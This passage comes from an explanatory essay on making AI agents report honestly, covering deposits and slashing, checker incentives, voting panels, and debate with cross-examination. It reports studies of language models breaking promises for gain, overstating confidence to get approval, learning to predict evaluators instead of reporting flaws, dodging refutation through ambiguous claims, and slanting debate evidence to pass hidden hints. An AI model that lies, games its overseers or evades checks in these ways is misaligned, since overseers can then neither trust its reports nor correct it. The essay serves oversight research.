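Doubling the stake halves the lying because it also doubles the checker's reward, which makes checking worthwhile even when lies are half as common. The checker also checks less often. The lie rate is c/(αS), which does not depend on what the agent gains. If the gain rose from 10 to 40, the checker would examine half the reports instead of a fifth, and the agent would still lie in 5 per cent of all reports. Mamageishvili and Felten find the same pattern in rollups. They regard their result as an upper limit on failure, since some real validators are altruistic or care about their reputation.

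The outcome is worse if opportunities to lie are rare. An agent can conceal a flaw only if it has found one. If it finds flaws in 3 per cent of codebases and hides them all, a check earns the checker 0.6 points on average but costs 1, so the checker never looks and every lie goes undetected.

An engineer who did her own audits could make lying unprofitable by committing to examine 21 per cent of reports. A checker whose only income is bounties cannot commit to this, because it earns nothing from an honest agent.

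Recruiting more checkers does not solve the problem either. If ten checkers replace one, each examines about 2 per cent of the reports, and the chance that anyone examines a given report stays at 20 per cent. The lie rate rises to about 5.5 per cent because the checkers expect to share the reward. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example of a rollup holding a billion dollars, going from one checker to 12 raises the rate of false claims almost sixfold, though only to about five in a million. They recommend using as few checkers as possible, with enough in reserve in case some go offline.

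A checker could also face a penalty for each lie it misses. A 20-point penalty would cut the lie rate in the example from 5 to 2.5 per cent. On a rollup, the theft of the funds would expose the checker's failure. In the security review, a missed flaw may never be discovered, and a checker that read the code and found nothing looks the same as one that never opened it.

### Giving checkers a reason to look

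Teutsch and Reitwießner proposed paying checkers for finding errors and making sure that there are some to find. Each of the two simpler schemes they considered has a flaw. Paying for every check attracts checkers but gives them no reason to check properly. Paying only for errors rewards proper checking, but nobody will look if they expect to find nothing.

In Truebit, the solver (whoever does the computation) prepares a right answer and a wrong one. About once in a thousand tasks, an unpredictable random draw requires the solver to submit the wrong one. A checker that reports the planted error wins a jackpot, and the customer still receives the right answer. The jackpot has to pay for all the checks that found nothing, so at this rate it must be at least 1,000 times the cost of a check.

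The engineer could do the same by hiding a flaw in 6 per cent of the codebases she sends to the checker and paying 20 points for each one it reports. A check would then earn 1.2 points on average and cost 1, even if the agent never lied. The checker would profit from checking everything it was sent, so the agent would have no reason to lie. To save money, she could send the checker only a random quarter of the reports. That is above the 20 per cent needed to deter lying, as long as the agent does not know which reports she has sent. The prizes would cost her about 0.3 points per report, averaged over all reports. Truebit's costs are much higher. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that customers would have to pay 5 to 50 times the cost of the task for verification.

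Large prizes also attract fraud. If the deposit were 10 coins and the expected jackpot 1,000, an agent could submit a wrong answer, challenge it under another name, and make 990. Truebit therefore requires deposits larger than the expected jackpot. In the security review, the planted flaws would also have to be as hard to find as real ones. Otherwise, the checker could collect its prizes with a quick scan and miss the real ones.

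Another remedy is to pay for correct checks of honest reports. Mamageishvili and Felten describe a scheme in which a checker must occasionally publish its result. The checker has to do the computation to learn whether its turn has come, and it loses its deposit if it misses a turn. If its turn comes up once in 20 reports and pays 22 points, checking earns an average of 1.1 points per report. This covers the cost of 1 point, and in equilibrium everyone checks every claim. Making the payments rare saves only a limited amount, because on average they must still cover the whole cost of checking.

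This works for computations because nobody can guess the result. A checker could guess "passes" without reviewing anything, so the engineer would need to ask for something that only a real review produces, such as the output of particular tests. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing the jackpots with evidence of this kind. Each participant submits a fingerprint of the computation's intermediate states mixed with its own secret, so that it cannot copy another's work.

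Neither remedy stops a liar from recovering its stake through a partner. If a successful challenger received all 40 points, a lying agent that expected to be challenged could have a partner challenge it first, and the pair would lose nothing. The engineer therefore destroys part of the stake. Truebit similarly gives challengers at most half of the liar's deposit. With half the stake destroyed, the pair loses 20 points, so in the worst case the effective stake is 20, and deterring lies requires checking a third of the reports instead of a fifth. Destroying more would increase the pair's loss but leave less for honest checkers. If they received only a quarter of the stake, the lie rate in the mixed equilibrium would double to 10 per cent.

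### Panels that vote

Some reports, such as a claim that an argument is sound, cannot be settled by a re-run or a demonstration. One option is to ask a panel whose members have stakes of their own. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes such panels to audit the written reasoning of language models. The system breaks the reasoning into segments and sends each one to computer programs, language models or people, depending on its difficulty. The auditors submit sealed votes, so they cannot copy one another.

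In their example for human auditors, a correct vote earns 6 points. An incorrect vote loses 8 points if the system slashes it and nothing otherwise. The probability of slashing ranges from 0.2 for auditors with the best records to 0.5 for those with the worst. At 0.5, an honest auditor who is wrong 30 per cent of the time expects to earn 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 points a vote, while a malicious auditor who is always wrong expects to lose 4.

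The same payoffs also reward auditors who do no work. An auditor that votes by coin toss gains 1 point per vote on average. If nine segments in ten are sound, one that approves everything unread is right 90 per cent of the time and averages 5 points per vote, more than the honest auditor earns. Planted errors would help here too, as would a larger reward for correctly reporting a flaw than for correctly approving a sound segment.

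Someone also has to decide which votes were correct. If the majority decides, the system pays auditors for agreeing with one another. Suppose an auditor finds a subtle flaw and thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that most of the others will see it. With the payoffs above, the expected payoff is −3 for an honest vote and +5 for a vote to approve. Sealing the votes does not help, because the auditor can still guess how the others will vote. Zhao and colleagues criticise voting schemes that assume the majority is right, particularly where checks are unreliable or one answer is far more common than the other, both of which are true of code reviews.

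Some companies are already building panels of AI models to settle disputes. At GenLayer, a blockchain project, validators running different AI models vote on a result. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, anyone can appeal by posting a bond, and the number of validators can double in each round. Those who appeal correctly receive a reward, and those who are wrong may lose the bond. *Agenti umjetne inteligencije dobijaju vlastiti online sud*, a July 2026 Forbes article, describes GenLayer's Internet Court for disputes between AI agents, which was then in beta testing. The court starts with five validators and allows 30 minutes for an appeal, and an appeal enlarges the jury to 11. Neither source establishes how often the verdicts are right.

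GenLayer bases its design on Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that a majority is more likely to be right than any one juror if the jurors judge independently and each is right more often than wrong. Five independent jurors who are each right 80 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 94 per cent of the time. But Lindsay Lin of the investment firm Dragonfly told Forbes that language models share training data and patterns of error. If all five jurors made the same mistakes, the jury would be right 80 per cent of the time, and adding six more jurors like them would not make it more accurate.

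## Whether AI agents respond to stakes and penalties

Taking 60 points from the coding agent works as a penalty only if someone bears the loss and the loss changes what the agent reports. A human contractor writes the report and also bears the loss. With an AI agent, someone can bear the loss without it changing the report, because the deposit may belong to a company, the model that writes the report may have no information about the deposit, and that copy of the model may stop running as soon as the job ends.

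### What an AI agent can lose

A penalty in the training reward can change the model directly, whether or not the model knows about the penalty. For this to work, the model must produce both honest and false reports during training so that they can be compared, and the checks must catch enough of the false ones. The honesty must also carry over to real work, where the reward no longer applies. The model cannot avoid the penalty by taking a new identity, because the developer adjusts the model itself and every later copy inherits the change.

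The deposit usually belongs to the agent's operator, so taking it does not change the model. The penalty improves reports only if the operator reacts, for instance by switching to a more honest model or checking reports before sending them. An operator that loses its deposit can return under another name, but it has to put up another deposit.

An overseer can also describe a loss in the prompt, for example by writing that the agent will forfeit 60 points if an audit contradicts it. The points don't have to exist, and the overseer can repeat the warning to every new copy. But the warning works only if the model believes it and acts on it. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) illustrates the importance of belief with a security game. An agent that tries to get past security gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if it fails, while an agent that reports honestly gains 10. Honesty is the better choice once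 the chance of being caught exceeds 45 per cent, and the agents start with different beliefs about that chance. An agent convinced that the chance is 60 per cent would stay honest even if it were actually close to zero, and would never discover its mistake because it would never try to get past security.

Losing permissions or reputation matters to an agent only if its present behaviour depends on what it will be able to do later and it cannot shed its identity. Suppose a good record earns the coding agent 2 points more per job than a newcomer gets, and it expects 30 more jobs. At a detection rate of 0.2, the 60 points at stake deter gains below 12. If the agent can register again for 5 points and rebuild its record in three jobs, it has only 11 points at stake, which deters gains below 2.2.

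### When approval is worth more than accuracy

Even an agent that responds to a penalty may gain more from misreporting than it loses to the penalty. Lovén and colleagues analyse an agent that states its confidence, incurs a penalty for inaccuracy, and benefits whenever the stated figure is high enough for the overseer to let it proceed. They prove a result they call the behavioral credibility trilemma. If some tasks exceed what the agent can reliably do, it can do any two of the following, but not all three: always choose the most useful action, always state its true confidence, and always act without a human stepping in.

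Suppose the engineer releases the code if the agent states a probability of at least 0.9 that it is sound. Release is worth 10 points to the agent, and the penalty is 100 times the Brier score. An agent whose true confidence is 0.7 has these options:

| Stated probability | Expected penalty | Gain from release | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 21 | 0 | −21 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 10 | −15 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 10 | −20 |

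The agent loses 4 points by exaggerating and gains 10. It stops at 0.9 because going higher would lose more points and gain nothing. In general, an agent with true confidence p overstates it to reach a threshold t whenever approval is worth more than K(t − p)², where K is the multiple applied to the Brier score.

A larger penalty narrows the range of agents that exaggerate. When K is 100, every agent with a true confidence between about 0.58 and 0.9 exaggerates. When K is 1,000, only those between 0.8 and 0.9 do. Agents just below the threshold exaggerate however large K is, because the penalty depends on the square of the exaggeration and is tiny for them.

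The engineer can allow for this by requiring a higher reported confidence. With K at 4,000 and a threshold of 0.95, agents with a true confidence between 0.9 and 0.95 will claim 0.95, while those below 0.9 will not find it worthwhile. She then releases exactly the code she wants to, although some of the reports are false. With K at 100 no threshold achieves this, because even if she required certainty, any agent with a true confidence above about 0.68 would claim it. The calculation also assumes that approval is worth the same on every task and that the agent cannot switch to an easier one.

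The engineer could look for exaggeration by comparing stated probabilities with how often the code turned out to be sound. About 150 known outcomes are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.2 with a 5 per cent risk of error, according to the formula of Lovén and colleagues, but detecting one of 0.05 takes about 2,400. An agent could also pass this test by stating its average success rate every time, which would give her no information about the particular code she is judging.

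One remedy is for a separate critic, rather than the agent that seeks approval, to report confidence in the work. A critic scored only on accuracy has no incentive to exaggerate, but it must know as much about the work as the agent does. Another remedy is a binding rule that sends doubtful tasks to a more capable person or system, with a way to block an agent that ignores the rule.

Lovén and colleagues also tested the payoff on answers from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model. The model answered each of 100 arithmetic, factual and coding questions up to 32 times. A program with access to the correct answers then picked the response with the best combined score for accuracy and approval. Without a bonus for approval, choosing among 32 responses instead of taking the first one cut the average Brier penalty from about 0.55 to 0.27. With an approval bonus weighted four times as heavily as accuracy,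 the penalty was about 0.39. When the threshold was 0.7 and clearing it earned a bonus, about 66 per cent of the responses chosen for the harder questions had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19 per cent without selection. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

In this experiment, the program chose the responses, and the experimenters calculated each confidence figure from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The model itself did not exaggerate, and it had nothing at stake. The experimenters measured calibration, the match between confidence and correctness. The results show which reports the payoff favours, and training on the same payoff could push a model towards them.

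### Honest reporting and predicting the evaluator

A different obstacle arises when the overseer rewards reports that look correct to her. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train an AI system to report what it believes about facts that its trainers cannot observe. In one example, an agent learns to label code as correct or faulty, with an engineer's labels as the standard.

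Suppose every label the engineer gives during training is right. An agent can then get a perfect score either by reporting its own view of the code or by predicting what the engineer would say. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that predicts the engineer an evaluation simulator. It behaves identically to the honest agent until the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to see, when the honest agent reports the flaw and the simulator approves the code.

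They prove that training may produce the simulator under two conditions. The evaluator must be liable to make mistakes somewhere outside the training cases, even if she makes none in training, and the training procedure must not favor any agent over another that performs equally well. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, in a pattern that an agent can learn, then every agent that performs as well as possible is a simulator. For instance, if the engineer consistently overlooks timing faults, an honest agent loses reward whenever it reports one, while a simulator does not.

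Raising the penalty does not help. If all the labels are correct, neither the honest agent nor the simulator is penalised, and if the labels contain predictable mistakes, the honest agent is penalised more heavily. In the deterrence condition, the detection rate is zero for lies that the engineer cannot recognise.

The theorem for correct labels shows that training *may* go wrong, but not how often it will. Real training procedures probably favour one solution over another, at least slightly, and they might favour the honest one. Friedl and colleagues offer no experiments. They suggest basing feedback on inspection of a model's internal workings, which their theorem does not rule out because it covers only training based on behaviour. Better evidence would also help, because once a rival demonstrates a flaw that the engineer could not see, she can reward the agent for reporting it.

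### Penalties that agents learn from

In *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement*, Shao, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) trained agents under different penalties in a simulated market where households trade electricity. The market is based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which charges each participant for the loss its presence causes the others. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy if the market finds the best possible set of trades. Finding that set takes too long on small devices, so the simulated market accepts one that achieves at least a fraction α of the best total value, which can make false bids profitable.

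They calculate that an agent can gain at most (1 − α)C from a false bid, where C is a limit on how much one household can add to the total value. If the operator detects a false bid with probability ρ, honest bidding is an equilibrium when the penalty exceeds (1 − α)C/ρ. With C at 50, α at 0.8 and ρ at 0.5, the gain is at most 10 and the penalty must exceed 20. This is the same as the earlier deterrence condition when there are no false penalties.

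The limit on the gain from a false bid has only a one-sentence proof and may be too low. VCG payments give a bidder the value of any improvement its bid brings to the market as a whole. A false bid that led the approximate method to a much better set of trades could therefore earn the bidder more than this limit.

In the simulation, 12 agents, each a small neural network and not a language model, learned to bid by reinforcement learning (training on a reward). Penalties were subtracted directly from their rewards. With a fixed penalty, more than 90 per cent of behaviour was truthful when α was 0.8 or higher, but agents settled on profitable false bids when α was 0.6 or lower. In a borderline case, false bidding persisted at half the standard penalty, while doubling the penalty reliably produced honest bids. The smallest penalty that worked fell almost in proportion to 1 − α, as the formula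 predicts. Agents that experimented too little during training could still keep making false bids.

Shao and colleagues could measure honesty because the simulation contained each household's true valuation. But the simulated operator also used that valuation to decide whom to penalise, and in the standard setting it caught every deviation. An operator who knew the true valuations would not need to ask for bids. The experiment is good evidence that simple learning agents respond to accurately targeted penalties, but it does not show how an overseer could target them without already knowing the truth.

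*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) comes closer to the engineer's problem because it trains language models with an imperfect lie detector. If the detector flags an answer as a lie, the answer goes to expensive reviewers, who mark deception down heavily. If the detector misses the lie, the model scores higher than it would have for telling the truth. This resembles a slashing scheme in which a liar keeps its gain only if it is not caught.

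The experimenters varied the share of lies that the detector caught and held everything else fixed. As this share fell, lying rose sharply in models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which a model learns from its own trial answers. With another training method, lying rose only somewhat and stayed far below the GRPO level. The loss actually shaped the model, and the experiment measured lying directly. The direction of the effect fits the deterrence condition, but that condition does not include how a model learns, so it cannot explain why the two training methods led to such different amounts of lying.

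### Deposits that limit an agent's influence

*BE-CTDE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds deposits to the training of agents that learn to cross a grid without colliding. These agents are not language models either. Each of eight agents stakes one token per episode. At the end of the episode, the system compares a sample of each agent's moves with those a shared policy recommended. It takes the deposit of any agent whose total deviation exceeds the group average by more than 1.5 standard deviations. The others get their deposits back with a 10 per cent reward and, in some versions, a share of the forfeited deposits. An agent's balance then determines how much its experience counts in training the shared policy.

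The deterrence condition applies here too, with the deposit plus the missed reward as the stake. But the detection rate depends on how the other agents behave, because disruptive agents raise the average that the system compares each agent with. The system can flag at most two of the eight agents at once, so when five are disruptive, at least three of them keep their deposits and may collect a share of the tokens that others lost.

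When three of the eight agents were disruptive, the other five all reached their goals in 100 per cent of test episodes with the token version, 96 to 97 per cent when the system flagged deviations but had no tokens, and zero without any defence. The token version also had fewer collisions and a higher success rate than flagging alone in all 24 test conditions, but the conditions reused the same trained policies, so they are not independent confirmations.

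The tokens helped by reducing how much the shared policy learned from the disruptive agents, not by deterring them. Those agents followed fixed scripts, such as blocking a path or occupying another agent's goal, so no loss could change their behaviour. The study did not measure honesty, and it assumed that agents could not return under new identities. It does suggest that slashing could be useful even if agents don't respond to it, because the engineer could give less weight to reports from an agent that has lost deposits before.

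### Language models with something at stake

Language models sometimes lie for gain in games, and how often they do so depends heavily on the game. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) measured how often models broke public promises in ways that raised their own payoff and made the group worse off. In one set of six games, the average rate was 22 per cent for GPT-5, 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3 per cent for Qwen3-30B. GPT-5's rate was 83 per cent in one game, 50 per cent in another and zero in the other four. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the figures are most useful as evidence that an average lying rate can hide large differences between situations.

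A broken promise is also not quite the same as a false report, since a model may mean what it says and then change its mind. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) has the same problem, because it counts an agent as deceptive whenever its contribution differs from what it said it would give by more than 5 tokens, or 25 per cent.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) makes reputation the stake. Language models act as merchants in a simulated marketplace, where complaints about fabricated claims lower a merchant's reputation and reduce its sales. Some complaints are unfounded, so the main penalty rule tolerates a certain number of complaints. A merchant that calculated perfectly could hide a small amount of fabrication within this allowance. The smaller the gap between the rates of justified and false complaints (q − f in the deterrence condition), the more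 it could hide.

When the experimenters instructed a language model to exploit the allowance, it overshot badly, with a fabrication level between 0.47 and 0.77, and its reputation collapsed. The harm to consumers was 0.24 to 0.35 under the main rule, which charges for every complaint above the allowance, and 0.52 to 0.71 under a rule that acts only when complaints cross a threshold. Harm was higher under the threshold rule because the merchant could profit between penalties. A merchant that calculated perfectly would have caused harm of 0.023, rising to 0.088 if the detection rate fell to 0.3 and to 0.125 if false complaints became four times as common.

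The loss existed only inside the simulation, but it affected the model's later sales, and the experimenters measured fabrication directly. Since they had told the model to exploit the rule, the test measures its skill at doing so more than its willingness to lie. The test also shows that deterrence is weak when it depends on the agent's own calculations, because an agent that misjudges the penalty may keep lying at a loss. The penalty still protected consumers here by reducing the number who dealt with the merchant.

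*How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) describes a case in which a language-model agent gave up a stake on AITRAP, a platform where such agents earn rewards by adding to a shared body of work across six problem domains. On 19 October 2026, the agent registered a claim that most links between domains would remain attached to a particular line of work. At the time, five of the nine links were. Nobody could have judged the claim as first worded, because the agent had not defined a link or specified which data would settle it.

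Three challenges from other agents led to a fourth version with a definite test. The agent would concede if the share was below half in the first snapshot of the platform that contained at least 20 links. When that snapshot arrived on 25 October, the share was 9 out of 79. The agent posted a refutation and gave up its stake, a 60 per cent claim on a reward pool.

This is weak evidence that stakes make agents honest, even though the loss was real on the platform. The original claim may have been an honest mistake, and the data were public, so a refusal to concede would have deceived nobody. There was only one event, and no comparison to an agent with nothing at stake. Lei and Lei also describe a check of the claim as "our own recalculation", so it is unclear how much the agent decided without them. The challenges had a clearer benefit, since they turned a vague claim into one that anyone could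 test. Lei and Lei predict that agents will refute themselves less often as stakes rise. If so, a large deposit might discourage false claims but make agents slower to admit the ones they have already made.

A controlled experiment could isolate the effect of the stake in such a case. A coding agent would gain 10 points from a false report, keep them even if caught, and be told that the overseer audits enough to catch one lie in five. The experimenter would vary only the stated deposit and count the lies. If the agent weighs expected losses, it should go on lying with a deposit of 20 or 40 points and stop once the deposit exceeds 50. If lying falls as much at 20 as it does above 50, the agent is responding to being warned, and the overseer cannot use the deterrence condition to decide how large the deposit should be. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of more than 1,500 cases, covers a broader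 range of settings for such tests. It treats incentive as one of four conditions that may lead agents to deceive, alongside pressure, opportunity and conflict.

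## Cross-examination: forcing an agent to commit to one account

A deposit deters lying only if someone can show that a report is false. On AITRAP, rival agents pressed for a definite test until a vague claim became one the data could refute. Debate turns this pressure into a game with a winner and a loser. Its designers later added cross-examination because debaters were using vague wording to avoid refutation.

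### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a debate game as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for their overseer. Two agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so neither agent gains by going easy on its opponent. Winning is the reward in training. Once trained, an agent can answer questions without a debate.

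In the security review, the coding agent might argue that the code is sound, and a rival might object that the login page accepts expired sessions. The agent replies that a later check rejects them, and quotes the lines. The rival answers that requests from the mobile app skip that check. The engineer can test this claim in a few minutes, and the result decides the debate. She never hears the hundreds of other points that the agents could have raised. A skilled rival will have chosen its strongest attack, so if that one fails, the others would probably have failed too.

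The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both agents will try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium of the game. They say that whether it is true in a given setting is an empirical question. Separately, they hope that training will find such an equilibrium and stay there.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which the judge was an image classifier. It had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels chosen by two competing agents. Competition raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. But pixels are more reliable evidence than sentences, because the agents could not falsify them and each pixel has only one meaning.

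### Why a short debate can settle a long question

Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,030 prime numbers up to 2²⁰ (about a million). The true number is 82,025. She and her opponent, Bob, can settle this by repeatedly halving the range, as in a disputed computation. Alice states how many primes lie in each half, Bob names a half that she has counted wrongly, and she splits that half again. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes 100 rounds, although no computer could check all those numbers one by one. Irving and colleagues assume the debaters have unlimited computing power and so know the counts anyway.

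"AI Safety via Debate" uses complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory they require, to describe which questions debate can settle. A polynomial-time judge, whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, stands in for the human. If one agent presents an answer with its evidence, this judge can settle the problems in a class called NP. If two agents debate for enough turns, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

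Memory is the natural measure of what debate can decide because a debate is a game. Alice wins if she has an opening statement and, for every reply Bob could make, a further statement, and so on until the judge rules for her. A computer can work out who wins by trying one sequence of statements at a time and erasing each before starting the next, so it needs little more memory than one transcript takes up. Debate therefore cannot decide problems outside PSPACE. Conversely, by a textbook theorem, every PSPACE problem can be written as a game of this form.

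The result assumes perfect play. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which ranks several safety proposals by the complexity class they reach, notes that debate reaches a smaller class without perfect play. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE.

### A claim with two meanings

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried the game with people. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how one expert honestly defended the right answer while another defended a wrong answer by any means. In free-form debates, the dishonest expert could often dodge questions. When asked about ice that froze unevenly, one pretended not to understand and replied with another question.

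The team then tried a stricter format. Each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims, the other raises objections, and the next round deals with just one disputed objection. The judge's ruling on the last, narrowest claim decides the whole debate. But each argument had to fit into 250 characters, which is often too few to define an unfamiliar concept, so a dishonest debater could wait to see which step was attacked and then choose the meaning that suited it.

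One puzzle concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest argument was that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Displacement is the volume of water that an object pushes aside. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and air weighs almost nothing. Suppose, then, that the ice weighs 900 grams and the bubble, all of it below the waterline, holds 400 millilitres:

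| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 500 ml | 900 ml |
| Air | 400 ml | 0 ml |
| Total | 900 ml | 900 ml |

"Its displacement increases" is true of the ice alone but false of the ice and air together. The tub overflows only if their total displacement increases. If the honest debater disputes the increase, the dishonest one says it meant the ice. If the honest debater accepts the increase but disputes that the tub overflows, the dishonest one says it meant the total.

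The judge cannot rule against every ambiguous debater, because the 250-character limit can make honest debaters ambiguous too. The honest debater can try to explain the switch, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably, even with a concept as simple as volume.

The coding agent could do the same. It might argue that the service is secure because it tested every entry point and none let an attacker in. "Every entry point" could mean only the public web pages, which it tested, or every route into the service, including an administration tool that it never opened.

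### Questioning a copy from before the attack

Barnes and colleagues responded with a rule that lets a debater question an earlier version of its opponent. The debater picks a previous claim, objection or answer and writes a question of up to 200 characters. The game restores a copy of whoever wrote the text to the moment just after writing it. The copy answers within the same limit, without seeing anything that followed. The questioner may show the exchange to the judge in place of an argument of its own. It can ask perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show, so the judge doesn't have to read the rest.

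Such copies are easy to make with a language model. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) suggests running the same model with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context. To cross-examine a copy about a particular claim, one would keep the messages up to that claim and remove the later ones.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and air below the waterline or only the ice. If the copy answers "only the ice", the honest debater accepts that the displacement increases and disputes the next step. The ice takes up 400 ml more below the waterline and the air 400 ml less, so nothing causes the water to spill.

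If the copy answers "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim about the iceberg itself. The air escapes rather than sinking lower in the water, and the total displacement stays at 900 ml.

The copy may also refuse to answer or say that neither description is right. The honest debater can then rephrase the question and, if that fails, show the judge the evasive replies. Barnes and colleagues hope this is enough but have not established that it is. A reply of "neither" might even be fair, since someone could also count the air that the iceberg displaces above the water. Still, a debater that will not say what a claim means should not be able to rely on that claim in its argument, and the honest debater can quote the refusal if its opponent tries to do so.

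### Why a liar loses either way

The same reasoning applies to any ambiguous claim X that a liar uses to reach a false conclusion Y. The liar argues that X is true and that X implies Y. Because Y is false, these two steps can't both be true under the same meaning of X. If the liar answers consistently about what X means, the honest debater can therefore tell which step to attack.

The liar could let its copies answer inconsistently. Suppose 60 per cent of them say "only the ice" and 40 per cent say "ice and air". The honest debater attacks the step that fails if the liar meant "only the ice", the more common answer. If the liar then claims it meant "ice and air", the honest debater shows the judge a copy that said "only the ice". The more common of two answers comes up at least half the time, so the chance that none of ten copies gives it is at most 1 in 1,024.

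The judge can see a contradiction without understanding icebergs. The two answers are like two conflicting votes in Casper, except that they come from an argument in ordinary language. But if the liar sticks to one false account, the judge still has to evaluate a step of the argument. In the security review, a copy of the coding agent might insist that "every entry point" included the administration tool. The rival would then need the log to show that the agent never opened that tool.

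### From PSPACE to NEXP

Police question suspects separately so that they cannot adjust their stories to match. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time judge can use a similar arrangement to verify any true statement in a class called NEXP. The judge questions two powerful provers who cannot communicate with each other, though they may have agreed beforehand to deceive it. A "yes" answer to a NEXP problem has a proof, but the proof may be exponentially long, far too long for the judge to read. NEXP contains PSPACE and is probably larger, though nobody has proved this.

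A single prover that remembers earlier questions can adapt each new answer to fit what it has already been asked. Separate provers do not know what the others have been asked, so they must answer as if all reading from one table written in advance. Cross-examination puts copies of a single debater in the same position. According to Barnes and colleagues, it expands the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP.

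A puzzle with 2¹⁰⁰ boxes shows how the proof works. Each box must contain a 0 or a 1, and the values must obey a vast list of rules, such as "boxes 5, 80 and 1,002 must not all be 0". A short program generates the rules, so the judge can look up any one of them. Alice claims she can fill the boxes without breaking a rule, but her solution is far too long to write out. Bob names one rule that he says it breaks. Three copies of Alice each give the value of one box in that rule, and the judge checks the three values against the rule.

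If Alice has a real solution, her copies answer from it and Bob cannot name a broken rule. If no solution exists, every table breaks some rule, and Bob names one that hers breaks. Each copy sees only one box, so it does not know which rule is in dispute. A copy that saw all three boxes could invent values to satisfy the rule, even if they contradicted her answers about other rules. If the copies vary their answers, Bob asks enough of them to find the more common value for each box and treats those values as Alice's table. The argument covers all of NEXP because every problem in the class can be rewritten as a puzzle of this kind.

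Alice's solution is an extreme case of a concept too big to define in the debate. Questioning separate copies of Alice commits her to her table, much as a hash commits a solver in Truebit, without anyone having to store the table.

Babai, Fortnow and Lund translated such puzzles into algebra, so that a false table would contain errors in many places and a few random questions would probably find one. This works only if the rules have an exact mathematical form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that central theorems about interactive proofs fail when the computation consults a black box, such as a person's judgement. Debate can still work then, because it relies on Bob rather than random questions to find the error, but this assumes that Bob wants to win and can find one broken rule in an exponentially long list.

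### Debaters with limited computing power

No real debater can search 2¹⁰⁰ boxes. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore considers problems that the honest debater could solve with a feasible amount of work, and gives only the dishonest one unlimited power. Its formal definition of cross-examination lets both debaters and the judge question copies of either debater that cannot communicate with each other, and lets the judge read selected parts of the debate rather than all of it. In the simplest protocol, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to an alleged mistake, and the judge checks only that step.

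*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-examination" to mean only this pointing, without copies. The paper measures how much of the debate the judge has to read. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits to find the disputed gate and three more to check it.

People often disagree in their judgements, so the 2023 paper also includes a protocol for uncertain steps. For example, Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and estimates a 75 per cent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob disputes this estimate, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 per cent. If Bob doesn't dispute it, a random draw with that probability decides whether the debate treats the study as flawed. For the draw, each debater gets a random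 number between 0 and 1 from a copy of the other debater. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. Neither copy sees the other's number, so neither debater can control the result.

The number of ratings does not grow with the length of the review, but with the constants in the paper, one dispute would take millions of ratings even if an error in the judgements changed the final probability by no more than the size of the error. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the number of ratings grows, but not for planning how many to collect.

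The tolerance in this protocol allows a subtler kind of dishonesty. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) proves that a debater can shade each probability slightly, win about as often as before, and convey information about something outside the debate. When debating whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, it could choose evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. These tiny hints accumulate over many rounds. The paper proposes letting the rival challenge the average error over recent rounds as well as each single error. Averaging over 100 rounds would expose a persistent slant about a tenth as large as a single-round check could, but would give the judge more work. The results are theoretical, with no experiments on trained models.

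### What the argument assumes

The case for cross-examination depends on four conditions:

- A copy knows nothing about what happened after the claim.
- Each debater can predict how copies of the other will answer.
- The judge rules against a debater who contradicts itself.
- Copies of an honest debater agree with one another.

Removing later messages from a model's context hides the later debate from a copy only if no other record of it exists. If a coding agent's copy can open the current codebase, it may find changes or notes that the original agent made after its claim, so the engineer also has to restore the files to their state when the claim was made. Copies that communicate on purpose would defeat the rule altogether. A question can also reveal information through its wording. "Did you test the administration tool?" hints at where the rival has found a problem, so the rival might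 hide that question among routine ones.

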